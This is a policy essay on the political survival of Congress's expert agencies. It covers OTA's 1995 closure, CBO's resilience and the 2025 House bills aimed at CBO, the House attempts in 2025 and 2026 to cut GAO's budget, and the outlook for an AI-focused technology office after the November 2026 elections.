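Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's backing. That seems unlikely in 1995, because the party most likely to back it had just lost both chambers. The most convincing explanation for the closure is that Republicans wanted to close an agency and chose the one that the fewest members relied on. The missile defence dispute probably made that choice easier.

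### Why CBO survived

CBO has faced angrier disputes than OTA ever did, including those over President Clinton's health plan in 1994 and the Republican health bill in 2017. The usual explanation for its survival is that the budget process can't run without it. Bruce Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, wrote that OTA's role was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies."

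That explanation is only partly right. Congress needs cost estimates to enforce its budget rules, but the Budget Committees can already use figures from sources other than CBO. The House also passed its 2017 health bill without waiting for CBO's new estimate. If CBO closed, Congress could continue the budget process with other estimates.

If Congress closed CBO, the most likely substitute would be the White House budget office, which Congress wanted to stop relying on when it created CBO in 1974. Cross and Gluck (2020) argue that Congress's nonpartisan bodies protect lawmaking from the executive branch and from interest groups. The Republicans who closed OTA were about to fight a Democratic president over spending, and they would have been foolish to depend on his figures. A majority that dislikes CBO's estimates therefore has good reason to change how CBO works, or look for an alternative,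 before it considers closing the office.

Three House bills introduced in early 2025 take that approach. H.R. 724, from Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, would make CBO publish the models, computer code and data behind its estimates. The argument for it, according to congress.wiki, is that researchers and members could repeat and check the calculations. The drawbacks are extra work for CBO and the risk that somebody could identify people in the data. The bill reduces that risk by letting CBO describe legally protected data instead of releasing it. A compute score would rely on companies' confidential figures, so the same rule would suit it and let outsiders at least check the method.

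H.R. 2666 would require CBO to review major laws every year for ten years after enactment. The reviews could show where CBO's forecasts tend to go wrong, although the office would often struggle to separate a law's effects from other changes in the economy. According to Congress Docket's *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025), the reviews would cover only laws that change mandatory spending or revenue by at least 0.25 per cent of GDP, or roughly $75 billion a year. No AI bill that CBO has scored comes close to that threshold.

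H.R. 2524, from Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, is the most radical of the three. It would let most House committee chairs get an estimate from one of the ten largest accounting firms, and that estimate would replace CBO's for budget enforcement. congress.wiki lists faster estimates and specialist knowledge as possible benefits and conflicts of interest as a risk. The conflict could be serious for the FRONTIER Act, because an accounting firm could estimate the cost of the bill's audits while hoping to sell them. A chair who wanted a low figure could also choose the firm most likely to provide one.

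Neither website records any action on these bills after April 2025, and they will lapse in January if Congress does not pass them.

### The attempt to halve GAO's budget

On 26 June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a 2026 funding bill for Congress that would have cut GAO's budget by 49 per cent.

| Fiscal year | GAO's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
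|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $933.7 million | $415.4 million | $811.9 million | $811.9 million |
| 2027 | About $860 million | $611.9 million | No vote by 30 July 2026 | Not settled by 30 July 2026 |

The House Legislative Branch spending bill also cut the Library of Congress by about 10 per cent. David Valadao, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee that wrote the bill, said Congress should "lead by example", according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Tom Cole, the full committee's chairman, gave a more pointed reason, saying he wanted to curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives", according to Duffany's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (2025).

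Cole's reason does not explain the size of the cut. By GAO's account, requests and legal duties take up at least 95 per cent of its resources, which leaves at most about $41 million for work it chooses itself, but the committee voted to cut $396.5 million. The committee also rejected an amendment that would have addressed his complaint directly by requiring GAO to notify it before starting work that nobody had requested.

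Democrats blamed the cut on a dispute over money that the administration had refused to spend. GAO investigates such cases under a 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold funds, and it had found violations. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, called White House anger over these findings "the only plausible explanation" for the cut. The bill gives her account some support because it would also have limited GAO's lawsuits under that law, which would save very little money. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) describes a provision that would have stopped GAO from suing unless Congress first passed a resolution allowing it.

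GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to cut staff by 63 per cent. In a letter quoted in Capitol Hill Citizen's *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2025), he said GAO would stop working on committees' requests and move those staff to work that the law requires. It would also scale back its science and technology work and stop all technical assistance, including comments on draft bills. Duffany reports that GAO provided such assistance more than 1,100 times in 2024. Help for committee staff on AI bills would therefore have been among the first services cut.

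The Senate committee rejected the cut in July 2025, approving its own bill by 26 votes to 1. The final law, signed in November after a six-week funding lapse, kept GAO's budget at the previous year's level. GAO's costs keep rising, so a flat budget still meant a smaller staff.

House Republicans tried again in 2026. Their bill for 2027 would cut GAO's funding by $200 million, or about a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* puts the resulting job losses at more than 1,000. The bill also revives the limit on lawsuits, which the committee voted 34 to 28 to keep.

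### Which safeguards work

A board split evenly between the parties, like OTA's, stops one party from choosing all the studies. OTA's board also gave the office some Republican defenders. The board was a weaker check on the work itself. Warner found that its meetings lasted less than an hour on average and that members usually approved proposals by acclamation, after aides had settled disagreements in advance. An even split also did not guarantee both parties equal influence. Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, left the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office.

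The yearly public counts by party in H.R. 10946 are untested, since there seem to be no such counts for OTA. They also could not show whether the office's answers were slanted. Carter's paper, the most damaging OTA ever published, would have looked balanced in a count by party because a Democrat, Paul Tsongas, and a Republican, Larry Pressler, jointly requested it.

The bill's fourteen-day replies, which would not need the board's approval, carry the same risk as that paper. A hurried answer about whether a model could help make a pathogen might reach the press as the office's official view, as Carter's opinion did. Labelling each reply as the work of a named analyst would help a little.

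Offering options without recommendations has a better record. OTA's supporters said that both sides often quoted its reports in floor debates, which suggests that opponents could trust the same document. But the practice can frustrate readers. One leading congressman complained that he needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list. The practice also did not save OTA. STAA's assessments avoid recommendations too, but that would not have protected it in 2025, because the dispute was about a different part of GAO's work, and a technology team inside a larger agency is exposed to that agency's disputes.

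Fixed terms protect the person in charge more than the office. OTA's director had a term of up to six years, but the board could end it early. Russell Peterson left after less than eighteen months as director, having quarreled with Senator Orrin Hatch over a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception. The head of GAO has a fifteen-year term and much stronger protection, so Dodaro could oppose the 2025 cut in public with little fear for his job. But his term ended that December, and the president nominates the successor. In July 2025, Senator Patty Murray proposed an amendment to have the legislative branch appoint GAO's head, but she withdrew it after a debate.

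An office's strongest protection is a legal duty to produce something. That duty helps explain why CBO has survived. It also protects work within an agency, as in Dodaro's plan, which would have kept the required reports and dropped the voluntary help. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly GAO report on AI verifiers, so that report would probably survive a budget cut, but advice to an aide drafting a definition of "frontier developer" would not, even though the advice might do more good. Requiring a coverage statement before floor votes would protect some of that work.

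Even a legal duty gives an agency only limited protection. An agency with half its staff can still meet a deadline by producing a less thorough report, and Congress can reassign the duty, as H.R. 2524 would.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

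Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the proposal.

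Either kind of committee could help a technology office. Under the 1972 statute that created OTA, the chair of any select or joint committee can request a study, so an AI committee would give the office a regular source of requests. It could also ask for a single study of a bill that eight committees now share. But the office could come to depend on that committee, much as OTA depended on a small group of chairs.

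More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system fails or someone compromises it, they plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the causes. Those contacts will often have a stake in the answer, so the caucus would benefit from independent analysts.

The change of majority should help GAO most directly. DeLauro and Adriano Espaillat, the senior Democrat on Valadao's subcommittee, are the most likely to lead work on the House's next funding bill for Congress, and both tried to raise GAO's budget in committee in 2026. If the current Congress does not finish the 2027 bill before it ends in early January, they may also be able to reverse that cut. President Trump would still have to sign the bill or let it become law without his signature.

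OTA's prospects are better than they have been for years, but still uncertain. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to reopen it, the same amount as in the 2019 attempt. Republican support is thin. Thom Tillis, who sponsored earlier Senate versions of the revival bill, did not plan to sponsor one in this Congress, according to Capitol Hill Citizen. Obernolte is the only Republican co-sponsor of H.R. 10946.

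Democrats could probably fund the office without many Republican votes in the House. If they did, the next Republican majority might inherit an office that few of its members had used, as happened in 1995. A new director could try to avoid that by encouraging Republicans to use the fourteen-day replies, which any member can request. Republicans could win back the House as early as November 2028, so the director would have less than two years to persuade enough of them.
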